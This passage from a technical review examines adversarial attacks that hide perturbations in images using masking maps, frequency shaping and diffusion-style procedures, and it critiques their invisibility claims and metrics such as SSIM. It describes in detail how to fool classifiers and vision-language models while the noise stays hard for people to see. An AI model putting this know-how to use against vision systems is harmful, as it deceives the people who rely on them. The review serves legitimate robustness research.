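where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. For small changes, the classifier's loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient, the amount by which the loss rises per step at pixel $i$. The best attack moves every pixel to its limit in the direction that raises the loss, which gives

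$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \alpha\sum_i |g_i|\, m_i.$$

Only the sum matters, so the attacker can lower the limit in one place and raise it in another. Suppose half of a photograph is sky and half is gravel, and the gradients are equally large in both. A limit of 2 steps in the sky and 14 in the gravel then has the same effect as a uniform limit of 8. If nine-tenths of the photograph is sky, a sky limit of 2 requires a gravel limit of 62 to match the uniform 8. The linear approximation is poor for changes that large, but it suggests that these attacks lose the most strength on pictures with little texture.

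### Dividing by local variation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, put a price on each change instead of a fixed limit. They compute the standard deviation $SD$ of each pixel and its eight neighbours, and define the distance between the clean image and the altered one as

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{SD(x_i)}.$$

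A change of 10 steps adds ten times as much to $D$ where neighbouring pixels vary by 4 steps as where they vary by 40. The attack is designed to make the classifier output a particular wrong label. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by its $SD$, changes the 20 pixels with the highest products by 0.01 of the full range, and repeats until $D$ reaches the user's chosen maximum.

Dividing by $SD$ assumes that the threshold is proportional to local variation. The measurements on photographs showed that this suits gravel, but it sets the threshold too high at edges, which have a large standard deviation and hide little noise. The formula leaves out brightness, spatial frequency and the size of the altered area. It also doesn't cap the change to any one pixel. Because the penalty is linear, changing one gravel pixel by 128 steps adds as much to it as changing 16 gravel pixels by 8 steps each, although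 the single pixel would probably be easier to spot.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. They judged visibility by looking at examples themselves and by computing $D$. On CIFAR-10, their attack had an average $D$ of 52, against 92 for an older attack that changes a few pixels drastically. This comparison is weak evidence about what people see, because their attack is designed to keep $D$ low.

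The comparison of success rates is more informative because it holds $D$ at 70 for every attack, a level that Luo and colleagues chose by eye. They added random noise to the altered CIFAR-10 images and counted how many kept the wrong label. With the strongest noise, 62% of the images from their own attack did, compared with 21.5% for the fast gradient sign method. After JPEG compression, the figures were 76% and 52.3%.

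*CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of the same weighting to small pictures of traffic signs and had to set the maximum distance separately for each image, at 520 for a speed-limit sign and 250 for a children-crossing sign. The attack on the speed-limit sign succeeded at a distance of 434. On the children-crossing sign, the distance passed 250 after 5 rounds, but the classifier gave the wrong answer only after 21, when the noise was plainly visible. If $D$ measured visibility well, the same maximum would work for both signs.

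### Sparing straight edges

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) addresses part of the edge problem. Its attacks change only a few pixels, but without a further limit those pixels take on extreme colours and stand out. Capping each change at 0.1 of the range, about 25 steps, still left visible marks on plain backgrounds.

Their map looks at three pixels in a row and three in a column, each centred on the pixel in question, and takes the smaller of the two standard deviations:

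$$\sigma = \sqrt{\min\{\sigma^{(x)}, \sigma^{(y)}\}}.$$

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A pixel with value $x$ may change by at most $\kappa\,\sigma\,x$, where $\kappa$ is 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and $\sigma$ depends on the smaller of two standard deviations, one for nearby values in the pixel's row and one for those in its column. Along the vertical side of a building, the values in a column are all the same, so the smaller deviation is zero and the pixel may not change at all. Gravel varies in both directions, so its pixels may change more.

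The formula is easy to try on the earlier examples:

| Pixel | Smaller deviation (steps) | Largest change (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly flat sky, value 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky with slight grain, value 200 | 1 | 5 |
| Gravel, value 110 | 45 | 18 |
| Vertical edge between 200 and 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge between 200 and 100, light side | 47 | 34 |

The rule protects only edges that line up with the pixel grid. A roof edge that slopes at 45 degrees gets nearly twice the limit of the gravel. Croce and Hein took the square root to enlarge the set of possible attacks, but it raises small deviations the most, so a trace of grain in the sky allows a change of 5 steps. Random grey noise over a light sky becomes visible at about 2 or 3 steps by the earlier estimates. A few scattered pixels are harder to see than noise over the whole sky, but the map doesn't account for how many pixels will change.

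Croce and Hein's attack moves all three colour values of a pixel up or down together, because they wanted to alter its intensity and not its hue. This makes sense for tiny pictures that a viewer enlarges, since an odd-coloured pixel becomes an odd-coloured block. At one image pixel per screen pixel, though, the eye resolves brightness better than colour, so the attack makes the kind of change the eye is more sensitive to.

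The limits make the attack much weaker. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 88%, which fell to about 2% under an attack that could set 10 pixels to any colour. When the map limited the changes, accuracy was higher even though the attack was allowed to alter 100 pixels. It was 28% under the stronger version of the attack and 52% under the version that changes fewer pixels. Croce and Hein judged from examples, without a panel of observers, that the stronger version also left more visible marks at the same $\kappa$. They suggest that this is because it uses its whole allowance of pixels and sometimes pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. The map treats each pixel on its own, so two perturbations can obey the same map and differ in visibility.

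### Local entropy and a user study

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, used entropy in place of standard deviation. For each pixel, they sort the grey values of its neighbourhood into bins and compute

$$S = -\sum_{p} p\log p,$$

where $p$ is the share of pixels in each bin. A uniform patch has an entropy of zero, and a patch with many different values has a high one. They start from a standard attack, the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, and multiply each step by a strength map built from $S$.

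Entropy measures how varied the grey values in a patch are, but not how far apart they lie. If each grey value has its own bin, a patch with equal shares of 16 neighbouring values has the same entropy as one with equal shares of 16 values spread over the whole range, although the second has far more contrast to hide noise. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the values sit in the patch. Göpfert and colleagues noticed faint marks around strong edges in their own results.

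Their user study is the most direct test of this family of attacks. They took 80 photographs from ImageNet and made two altered copies of each, one with the standard attack and one with the entropy version. Both attacks continued until the classifier gave a chosen wrong label 99% confidence. The overall limit was the full range of pixel values, so only the number of steps restricted the largest change. The attacks could take up to 1,000 steps of about one pixel value each. For the study, they also simplified the map to a threshold, so pixels with an entropy above 4.2 received the full step and all others received none.

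The 35 participants saw 240 pairs in random order, with each original shown beside itself, beside the standard attack and beside the entropy attack. After viewing each pair for 5 seconds, they clicked "Identical" or "Different". They called the entropy pairs identical more than half the time and the standard pairs less than half the time, a very large difference of 2.3 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). They almost always recognised truly identical pairs.

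In the last comparison, which matters most for a claim of invisibility, Göpfert and colleagues tested whether participants called the entropy pairs identical at least as often as the truly identical pairs. They rejected this hypothesis, which means participants noticed the hidden noise some of the time. Yet they conclude that people did not perceive the entropy images as different from the originals. The results support the weaker claim that switching off the noise in low-entropy regions makes it much harder to see in a 5-second comparison. The study also compared two attacks of unlimited strength, so it doesn't show how the entropy attack would compare with an attack under a uniform budget of 8/255.

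### Limits taken from a JND map

*AdvJND*, by Zhang and colleagues, brought in the kind of map that engineers use for compression, which covers brightness as well as texture. The method keeps only the map's relative values:

1. Compute a JND value for every pixel, taking the larger of the brightness and texture terms.
2. Square it.
3. Rescale the squares so that the largest equals ε.
4. Divide any limit below ε/2 by 4.

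The largest change is still ε, and every other pixel gets less. In the main comparison, ε is 0.2, or 51 steps. If gravel with a JND of 6.9 has the highest value in the picture, it gets all 51 steps, over seven times its threshold. A sky with a JND of 4.7 gets $(4.7/6.9)^2 \times 51 / 4 \approx 6$ steps, which is also above its threshold. If the picture also contains a black patch, where the brightness term reaches 20, the patch gets 51 steps, while the gravel's limit falls to 1.5 and the sky's to less than 1. A single dark corner can therefore lower the limits across the rest of the image, and JND maps are least reliable in dark regions.

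Zhang and colleagues judged the results by eye and by comparing edge directions before and after the attack. On photographs, they found that their attack at ε = 0.2 looked about as good as a uniform attack at ε = 0.01 (less than 3 steps) and fooled the classifier more often.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, keep the absolute values. They use Yang's combination of brightness and texture and multiply the map by a constant between 2.2 and 2.35, because the attack is too weak without it. They justify the factor with informal trials in which going over the threshold occasionally did little harm. But the factor applies everywhere, so a flat sky at brightness 200 gets a limit of 10 or 11 steps. That is several times the flat-region estimates and not much less than the uniform 14 in their comparison.

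Ten volunteers saw each clean image together with its altered copy for two seconds and rated the copy from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (distortion almost imperceptible). Wang and colleagues had tuned the strength so that the uniform and mapped attacks succeeded about equally often. Mapping raised the ratings by about one point for each of the three attacks they tried, from 1.8 to 2.9, from 2.1 to 3.2 and from 2.2 to 3.2. A score of 3 means fair quality with acceptable distortion, so the typical rater could still see the noise. A variant with separate limits for each wave pattern scored between 3.6 and 3.8.

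These two papers allow a direct comparison with a uniform limit:

| Attack and images | Uniform limit (steps) | Success, uniform | Success, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one step, photographs | 51 | 56% | 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues, repeated steps, photographs | 51 | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, repeated steps, clothing pictures | 51 | 94% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues, one step, unseen classifiers | 14 | 27.8% | 27.8% |
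| Wang and colleagues, strongest baseline, unseen classifiers | 14 | 49.5% | 50.3% |

The clothing pictures have plain backgrounds and little texture, and the map lowered the repeated attack's success by 11 points on them, against 1 point on photographs, as the linear approximation would suggest. With 51 steps, though, the repeated attack fools nearly every photograph with or without the map, so the 1-point loss is not strong evidence that the map has little effect on success. Wang and colleagues' comparison is more demanding, because their attacks had to fool six classifiers other than the one used to compute the noise. When they matched the image quality of the two versions, the map raised success by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points, a small gain for an attacker who cares mainly about success.

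### Adding brightness and colour to the weighting

*GreedyFool*, by Liu and colleagues, combines the most visual effects of any attack in this line. Its cost for one pixel is

$$\sum_{c\in\{r,g,b\}} \lambda_c\,\frac{P_c}{SD_c}.$$

$SD_c$ is the local standard deviation in each colour, as in Luo and colleagues' formula. The weights $\lambda_c$ are 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, so a change in blue counts least. $P_c$ replaces the raw size of the change with the sum of 1/JND over every grey level between the background and the new value, using the brightness curve from Chou and Li's map. $P_c$ is therefore several times larger for ten steps up from mid-grey, where the threshold is 3, than for ten steps up from black, where the threshold is 20.

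The attack needs only the classifier's confidence scores. It tries 12,000 candidate changes, each with a position and a colour, and ranks them by how much they lower the confidence per unit of penalty. It then adds the best ones to the image until the classifier gives the wrong label.

The attack fooled the classifier on all 1,000 test images, but this is weak evidence of efficiency because the attack has no limit and continues until it succeeds. In each of ten CIFAR-10 examples, it changed one or two pixels by between 2 and 247 steps. A change of 200 steps would be far too large under an L-infinity budget, but here it carries only a small penalty if the pixel's surroundings vary enough.

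Sixty participants rated how much altered CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals, from 0 for no difference to 10 for a complete difference, with 5 seconds per image. *GreedyFool* had the lowest average difference in every class of image, ahead of Luo and colleagues' attack and one that changes a single pixel without accounting for human vision. The scores rank the three attacks but don't establish the threshold at which changes become visible. They also don't show which of the added effects helped, because the attacks also differed in how they searched for pixels to change.

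The formula still omits spatial frequency and the pattern of the noise, and it counts the outline of an object as texture. An unrelated 2020 attack, also called *GreedyFool*, replaces the formula with a distortion map from a trained neural network. It uses the map and the gradient to choose which pixels to change, then drops the unnecessary changes.

### The work of 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have mostly reused these ideas inside larger systems. *IAP* (2025) applies a sensitivity weighting to an adversarial patch, a small altered area that an attacker adds to a picture. It multiplies the size of each pixel's change by a sensitivity value, averages over the patch, and adds the result to the quantity that the attack minimises. This penalty doesn't set a limit for any individual pixel, so a large change can remain if it fools the classifier well enough.

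*SEGA* (2025) attacks programs that score image quality. It first changes every pixel by exactly ε, then removes noise that hardly affects the score or that a JND map marks as too visible. The largest change stays at ε, and the map only determines where noise may remain.

*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses a mask to confine the noise to a chosen region and applies the same ε throughout that region. Fewer pixels change, but a patch of sky inside the mask can receive as much noise as gravel. Whether this makes the noise less visible depends on where the mask lies.

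*VIP* (2025) provides the strongest recent argument against a fixed budget. It alters images so that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, fail to detect the parts that a user wants to keep private. Its main version has no pixel limit. Adding a limit of 0.2 (51/255) made the altered images less similar to the originals. The paper attributes this to texture, because under a fixed limit the attack settled on solutions that left visible noise in flat regions. However, similarity was measured by image metrics, not human viewers, and a limit of 51/255 is too loose to show much about budgets such as 8/255.

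Some of the newest methods optimise something other than masking. *Location Matters* (2026) protects photographs of faces from people who want to train image generators on them. It keeps a single ε, changes only a fixed number of pixels, and penalises noise in the parts of the face where changes are most conspicuous, an effect that pixel maps ignore.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) moves noise to the locations that an importance score ranks highest, regardless of how visible it is there. On ImageNet, as the share of the noise in the top tenth of locations rose from 10.5% to 21.2%, the attack's success rate rose from 24.0% to 40.8%. The average change per pixel was no larger than in the attacks it was compared with, but the largest change was consistently larger, and the similarity scores indicated that the extra success came with lower visual quality. Varying the limit from pixel to pixel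 therefore hides noise only if the limits follow what the eye can see.

Attacks with one limit for all pixels remain common, and their visibility varies a good deal even when that limit is the same. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each looked at 40 images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The researchers had told them that half of the images were clean, but all 40 were altered, so the percentages rank the attacks by visibility and are not detection rates.

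### Why a similarity score cannot confirm that noise is unseen

Many of these papers support their claims with SSIM or a relative of it. SSIM compares the two images window by window and averages the results. If the noise is unrelated to the picture and leaves the average brightness of a window unchanged, the score for that window reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma^2 + c}{2\sigma^2 + s^2 + c},$$

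where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the picture, $s$ that of the noise, and $c$ is a constant, 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Texture raises $\sigma$ and pulls the score towards 1, so SSIM has a crude form of texture masking built in.

With noise of ±8, a flat sky scores 0.48 and gravel with a standard deviation of 45 scores 0.985. Averaging these scores hides the visible noise in the sky. A picture that is nine-tenths gravel and one-tenth sky scores 0.93 overall, even though the noise in the sky is at least three times its threshold and almost anyone would spot it. A picture that is all sky, with noise of ±2, gets nearly the same score, about 0.94, but its noise is close to the threshold and many people would miss it.

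SSIM also doesn't account for viewing distance, and its score depends only weakly on how fine the noise is. One-pixel and two-pixel stripes, both at ±8 on a flat sky, get nearly the same score. At the desktop distance used earlier, the one-pixel stripes have a contrast slightly below the visibility threshold, while the two-pixel stripes have almost four times the threshold contrast.

SSIM, like these attacks, overestimates how well an edge hides noise. A window that is half sky at 200 and half wall at 100 has a standard deviation of 50, so noise of ±8 scores 0.99 there, as it does on gravel, although the edge hides far less. An attack that follows local variance will therefore score well on SSIM whether or not its noise is hidden.

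Wang and colleagues' mapped attacks scored high on a multi-scale version of SSIM, between 0.90 and 0.93, but volunteers rated the same images about 3 out of 5.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) treats such scores more carefully. Its noise of 8/255 had an average SSIM of 0.89. Cropping two pixels from a clean image and resizing it gave a worse SSIM, although the result does not look noisy. The two changes scored about the same on LPIPS, which compares the signals that two images produce inside a trained network. The paper reports that the adversarial noise was visible on close inspection in a minority of images, and it does not claim that the noise is invisible.

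## Attacks that shape noise by frequency and smoothness

An attacker can also hide noise by changing its pattern. As the stripes on the light sky showed, noise with the same budget can fall below the detection threshold or far above it, depending on how fine it is. Noise is hardest to see when it is very fine or so smooth that it barely varies across a region.

### Noise as smooth as the image beneath it

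*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019; a different group from the one behind *AdvJND*) makes noise smooth where the image is smooth. The noise is nearly constant across a sky but can jump at the horizon and vary freely in gravel.

The method links neighbouring pixels $i$ and $j$ with a weight $w_{ij}$, which is high when the two pixels have similar colours. It starts from any noise $z$ and finds the noise $r$ that minimises

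$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\|\hat r_i - \hat r_j\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|r - z\|^2,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the noise at pixel $i$ divided by the square root of that pixel's total weight. The first term penalises differences between similar neighbours, and the second keeps $r$ close to $z$. For photographs, $\alpha$ is 0.997, so smoothness dominates. Zhang and colleagues put this smoothing inside the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier. The attack adjusts $z$ until the smoothed version works.

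Suppose the image is perfectly flat and each pixel has equal links to its four nearest neighbours. At 60 pixels per degree, smoothing leaves stripes of 1 cycle per degree with about half their amplitude, stripes of 3.75 cycles per degree, which the eye detects best, with 7%, and one-pixel stripes with 0.3%.

Smooth noise can have a larger norm and still be harder to see, because a norm doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. Raising every pixel of a sky by 8 has the same norm as adding random speckle of ±8, but it leaves the sky as plain as before. Someone switching between the original and the changed image might notice that one sky is lighter. Partial smoothing would make the noise more visible, because it turns fine speckle into blotches of a size that the eye sees easily.

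There is little evidence that larger noise can be less visible. In one example picture, the smooth attack had a larger norm than the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, and Zhang and colleagues judged the smooth noise invisible even under magnification. On average, though, the smooth attack had the smaller norm. Against the Inception-v3 classifier, its L2 norm was 3.00, compared with 4.91 for the ordinary attack, or about 1.5 and 2.4 steps per pixel value (root mean square). Both fooled the classifier 99% of the time. A simpler attack without smoothing had a norm of 1.80 and succeeded 100% of the time, and adding smoothing raised its norm and lowered its success rate.

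The magnification test also favours smooth noise, because it subtracts the local average from a picture and amplifies the rest. In a flat region, smooth noise mostly shifts the local average, so the subtraction removes most of it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test observers.

Smoothing made the attack less reliable against defences. Against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial images, the smooth attack succeeded 75% of the time and the ordinary one 95%. Pictures with long, flat stripes were also hard to attack smoothly, because the noise had to stay constant along every stripe.

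### One pattern for every photograph

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most of the images it is added to. The attacker doesn't know the images in advance, so they can't hide the noise in texture, but they can control its frequency.

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, limited each DCT coefficient instead of each pixel. For the wave pattern with indices $k_1$ and $k_2$, which run from 0 to 7 and rise with fineness, the threshold is

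$$t(k_1,k_2) = \frac{255\;T(k_1,k_2)}{2\,c_{k_1}c_{k_2}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})}.$$

$T$ is the smallest visible change in luminance, and the rest of the formula converts it into a coefficient. The constant $c_0$ is $\sqrt{1/8}$ and every other $c_k$ is 1/2. $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the screen's white and black, here 175 and 0 cd/m². $T$ comes from the luminance model that image engineers use to choose JPEG settings:

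$$\log_{10}T = \log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta} + K\,(\log_{10}f - \log_{10}f_{\min})^2.$$

The second term is a parabola with its lowest point at the frequency $f_{\min}$. The factor $r = 0.7$ raises the threshold for diagonal patterns by up to 43%, because people see them less well. $\theta$ is an angle that depends on the pattern's direction. Deng and Karam assumed a mid-grey background and a viewing distance of 60 cm, which gives about 33 pixels per degree. The other constants then come to $T_{\min} \approx 0.93$ cd/m², $K \approx 2.9$ and $f_{\min} \approx 5.4$ cycles per degree. Random noise of ±10 changes every coefficient by about 10 (root mean square), so it compares with the thresholds like this:

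| Pattern ($k_1$, $k_2$) | Cycles per degree | Threshold | Noise of ±10 relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2.1 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0, 7 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
| 7, 7 | 20.4 | 34.4 | 0.3 |

Deng and Karam set their limits at twice these detection thresholds. If every coefficient reached its limit, the average pixel change would be about 23 steps, more than double that of the ±10 noise, and the ten finest of the 64 patterns would hold 58% of the noise power. But every coefficient would also be above its detection threshold. They describe noise at middle and high frequencies as nearly imperceptible, based on example pictures.

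They also trained separate perturbations for low, middle and high frequencies. The middle-band perturbation fooled the classifier far more often than the low-band or high-band one, and 0.7 percentage points more often than a standard universal perturbation with a pixel limit of 10. Combining the middle and high bands raised the fooling rate to 91.7%. The middle band covers roughly 6 to 16 cycles per degree at their viewing distance, so it includes the detail that is easiest to see according to their own thresholds.

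Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, then attacked classifiers that identify materials and surfaces. They multiplied each threshold by a factor that depends on frequency:

$$\lambda(f) = \lambda_l\,(1-S) + \lambda_h\,S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f-4)}}.$$

For most of their datasets, $\lambda_l$ was 0 and $\lambda_h$ was between 1.5 and 3, so the coarsest patterns got very low limits and the finer ones got limits above the threshold. They found that raising the limits at high frequencies made the attack more effective without making the noise much easier to see, while raising them at low frequencies made it much more visible.

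However, their "high" frequencies start at 4 cycles per degree, below the 5.4 at which the eye is most sensitive in their model. With $\lambda_h = 3$, a pattern at 6.2 cycles per degree may reach 2.7 times its visibility threshold. The pictures showed ground, fabric and similar surfaces, whose texture probably hid the noise. The same noise would probably be visible on a clear sky.

On four of the six datasets, the new attack fooled classifiers 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points more often than a comparable attack with a pixel limit of 10. On the other two, it fooled them slightly less often. Deng and Karam judged visibility from pictures and from a similarity score designed for textures. In one example, a rival attack scored better even though they considered its colour distortions plainly visible.

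### Noise confined to the finest detail

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced an attack called SSAH in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. They are not the group behind the 2018 attack that divides by local variation. SSAH pushes the network's internal description of an image away from that of the original and towards that of the least similar image in the same batch. It also penalises any change to the image's coarse content.

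To isolate the coarse content, SSAH uses a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine parts. With the Haar wavelet that Luo and colleagues chose, keeping only the coarse part amounts to replacing each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. If $\phi$ is that operation, the penalty is

$$D = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered image. Adding 8 to all four pixels of a block costs something, while adding 8 to two of them and subtracting 8 from the other two costs nothing.

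Averaging is linear, so the image cancels out and $D$ depends only on the noise. The same noise therefore gets the same penalty on sky as on gravel. Luo and colleagues motivate the penalty by comparing a smooth background with dense bubbles, where noise is harder to see, and they report that their noise falls mostly on places such as object edges. Another part of the attack must cause that placement.

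The penalty can also miss visible noise. Stripes two pixels wide, shifted by one pixel relative to the blocks, average to zero in every block and so add nothing to the penalty. At ±5, about the largest change SSAH makes on small images, these stripes would be more than twice the detection threshold on the light sky at the desktop distance.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, among other image sets. Converting their norms to pixel steps gives:

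| Attack | Average change (steps) | Average change after 2 × 2 averaging (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| SSAH | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| Same attack without the penalty | 1.3 | 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| AdvDrop | 4.1 | 1.6 |

All four fooled the classifier on more than 99.9% of images. The penalty more than halved the coarse part of the noise but hardly changed the total, so most of SSAH's advantage over the Carlini–Wagner attack comes from attacking the network's internal description. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so people usually enlarge them. When they are enlarged ten times, one-pixel stripes have a frequency of 3 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive.

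AdvDrop, by Duan and colleagues, removes detail from the image instead of adding noise. An attack that only removes detail can change gravel a lot but cannot change a perfectly flat sky, which has no detail to remove. However, AdvDrop works on DCT blocks, and in *AdvAD*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) found an obvious grid pattern when they amplified its changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) removes detail that belongs to the original class and adds detail from an image of another class.

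Attacks can also hide noise in fine colour patterns, which the eye resolves poorly. PerC-AL, an attack from 2020, measures its changes with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look, instead of a pixel norm. In Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, PerC-AL's largest change averaged 46 steps, compared with 15 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The formula compares colours one pixel at a time, so it can't distinguish fine colour speckle from coarse blotches, which are easier to see. Fine colour noise is also fragile, because JPEG files commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness. In Li and colleagues' tests, PerC-AL with its default settings fooled an older classifier, ResNet-50, on 98.8% of images, but the newer ConvNeXt on only 10.3%.

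### Making the noise weaker everywhere

*AdvAD* has no rule about texture, frequency or colour, and aims for less noise overall. It borrows its procedure from diffusion models, which create images by removing random noise step by step, but it doesn't use a trained diffusion model. It works as follows:

1. Mix the original image with fixed random noise.
2. Remove the noise over 1,000 steps. If nothing else happened, this would return the original exactly.
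3. At each step, slightly alter the noise to be removed, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
4. Cap each alteration so that no pixel of the final image differs from the original by more than 8/255.

The final image is the original plus a weighted sum of these small alterations. The alterations shrink as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label, so the attack adds little noise once it has succeeded.

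Li and colleagues compared AdvAD with SSAH on four classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs:

| Classifier | SSAH success | AdvAD success | SSAH L2 norm | AdvAD L2 norm | SSAH L∞ norm | AdvAD L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 2.65 | 1.06 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| ConvNeXt | 84.6% | 100% | 2.24 | 1.49 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Swin Transformer | 96.3% | 100% | 2.41 | 1.19 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
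| VisionMamba | 49.8% | 99.7% | 1.95 | 1.62 | 0.028 | 0.016 |

For ResNet-50, AdvAD's average change is about 0.7 steps and its largest is about 2.6, compared with 1.7 and 8.4 for SSAH. By the earlier estimate, random colour noise becomes visible on a large light sky at about 2 steps, so AdvAD's noise could well go unseen there even without texture to hide it. But a coarse pattern can be visible below 1 step. Li and colleagues support their claim with image scores and enlarged examples. SSAH did better on one of those scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance, for ConvNeXt and VisionMamba, though it also failed more often on both. This score compares a network's responses to the clean and altered images.

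Weak noise less often fools classifiers it wasn't computed for. Noise that AdvAD computed for ResNet-50 in 1,000 steps fooled three other networks on 15% to 23% of images. Noise computed in 10 steps was nearly seven times as strong by L2 norm and fooled them on 38% to 44%.

The noise from an extreme version, AdvAD-X, averages about 0.2 steps. An ordinary image file can store only whole steps, so rounding erases most of this noise. The attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network.

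### What resizing and compression remove

Adversarial noise has no effect if resizing removes it before the image reaches the classifier. Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by averaging 2 by 2 blocks of pixels. SSAH defines coarse content with the same operation, so noise that incurs no SSAH penalty would disappear completely if the blocks lined up. For the small CIFAR-10 images, SSAH's average change would fall from 1.2 steps to 0.14. Random pixel noise would keep half its strength. Other resizing methods average the pixels differently and may remove less.

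JPEG compression creates a similar conflict on flat regions. It rounds each DCT coefficient to a multiple of some step size. If the step is twice the detection threshold $t$, the largest rounding error equals $t$, so a compressor tuned to human vision would use steps of about this size. In a flat sky, every coefficient except the block's average is zero, so noise smaller than $t$, which people can't see, rounds back to zero. Noise at $2t$, the limit in Deng and Karam's first paper, survives.

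Gravel is different because its coefficients are rarely zero. A change of $0.5t$ pushes a coefficient over a rounding boundary about a quarter of the time, and each crossing shifts the result by $2t$. Some of the noise therefore survives in texture, in altered form. Real JPEG files use many step sizes, so the match with human thresholds is only approximate.

Li and colleagues tested how well attacks on ResNet-50 survived three programs that try to clean adversarial noise from images. On average, SSAH's success rate fell from 99.7% to 21.5%, while PerC-AL kept 28.2%, AdvAD 37.4% and AdvDrop 39.1%. One program brought all four attacks to between 28% and 30%, which may mostly reflect mistakes caused by the cleaning itself. The attacks differed more on the other two, and SSAH did worst on both, as might be expected of a method that relies on fine detail. The size of the changes also matters,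 and AdvDrop's were about three times as large as AdvAD's. Li and colleagues also report that AdvAD held up better than the others at most levels of JPEG compression and of reduced colour depth.

Coarse noise survives resizing much better than fine noise. Luo and colleagues cite work showing that low-frequency noise is especially effective against defended models but also easy to see.

### Which frequencies models respond to

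Fine noise is useful to an attacker only if the model responds to it. If the attacker limits each DCT coefficient to its threshold $t_k$, and the loss rises by $G_k$ per unit change in coefficient $k$, the best attack raises the loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \sum_k |G_k|\,t_k.$$

This is the same sum as for per-pixel limits, with wave patterns in place of pixels. In Deng and Karam's formula, the finest diagonal pattern has a visibility threshold 11 times that of the most visible pattern. The finest pattern therefore contributes more to the attack than the most visible one, unless the model is at least 11 times less sensitive to it.

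The evidence for ordinary image classifiers is mixed. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which a network's answer depended largely on detail that people can barely see, and another study that found adversarial noise to be neither mainly fine nor mainly coarse. Deng and Karam's middle-band result suggests that the frequencies most important to a classifier can overlap with those most important to people.

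Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, directly measured the contrast sensitivity of eight open models that answer questions about images. They showed each model patches of noise filtered to a narrow range of frequencies, at contrasts from 0 to 80%, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They asked the question in 25 wordings and defined the threshold as the contrast at which the model answered "yes" half the time. This gave them a contrast sensitivity function for each model to compare with a standard human curve, which peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree.

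None of the models matched people in both the shape and the height of the curve. The correlation with the human shape ranged from 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5VL to 0.86 for the 3-billion-parameter version, so even related models differed widely. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. An attacker could exploit this extra sensitivity with fine noise, which would affect the model more than the viewer.

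Hernández-Cámara and colleagues then tested whether these curves predict mistakes. They added noise of equal strength at different frequencies to photographs and asked two InternVL3 models to classify them. Accuracy dropped most at the frequencies where each model was most sensitive. Removing detail at those frequencies also reduced accuracy most, though by less than adding noise did. They call the added noise adversarial, but it was random, so the experiment doesn't show which frequencies an optimised attack would use. They also report results for only these two models, chosen as representative of those whose sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies.

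A model's tendency to say "yes" affects its measured sensitivity, as it does with people. For some models, the answers also changed considerably with the wording of the question. The shapes of the curves are probably more reliable than their heights, if the tendency to say "yes" doesn't vary with frequency.

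## Testing visibility with human observers

Predicted thresholds for noise on photographs are often wrong by a factor of 1.7 or more, and most of the attacks described so far rest their claims on example pictures or similarity scores. An experiment with observers answers the question more directly, for one kind of noise on one set of images. A thorough one has six steps:

1. Choose whether observers see the original image, and whether it appears beside the altered one or alternates with it.
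2. Fix the screen, the size of the images on it and the viewing distance.
3. Include clean images, and record how often observers call them altered.
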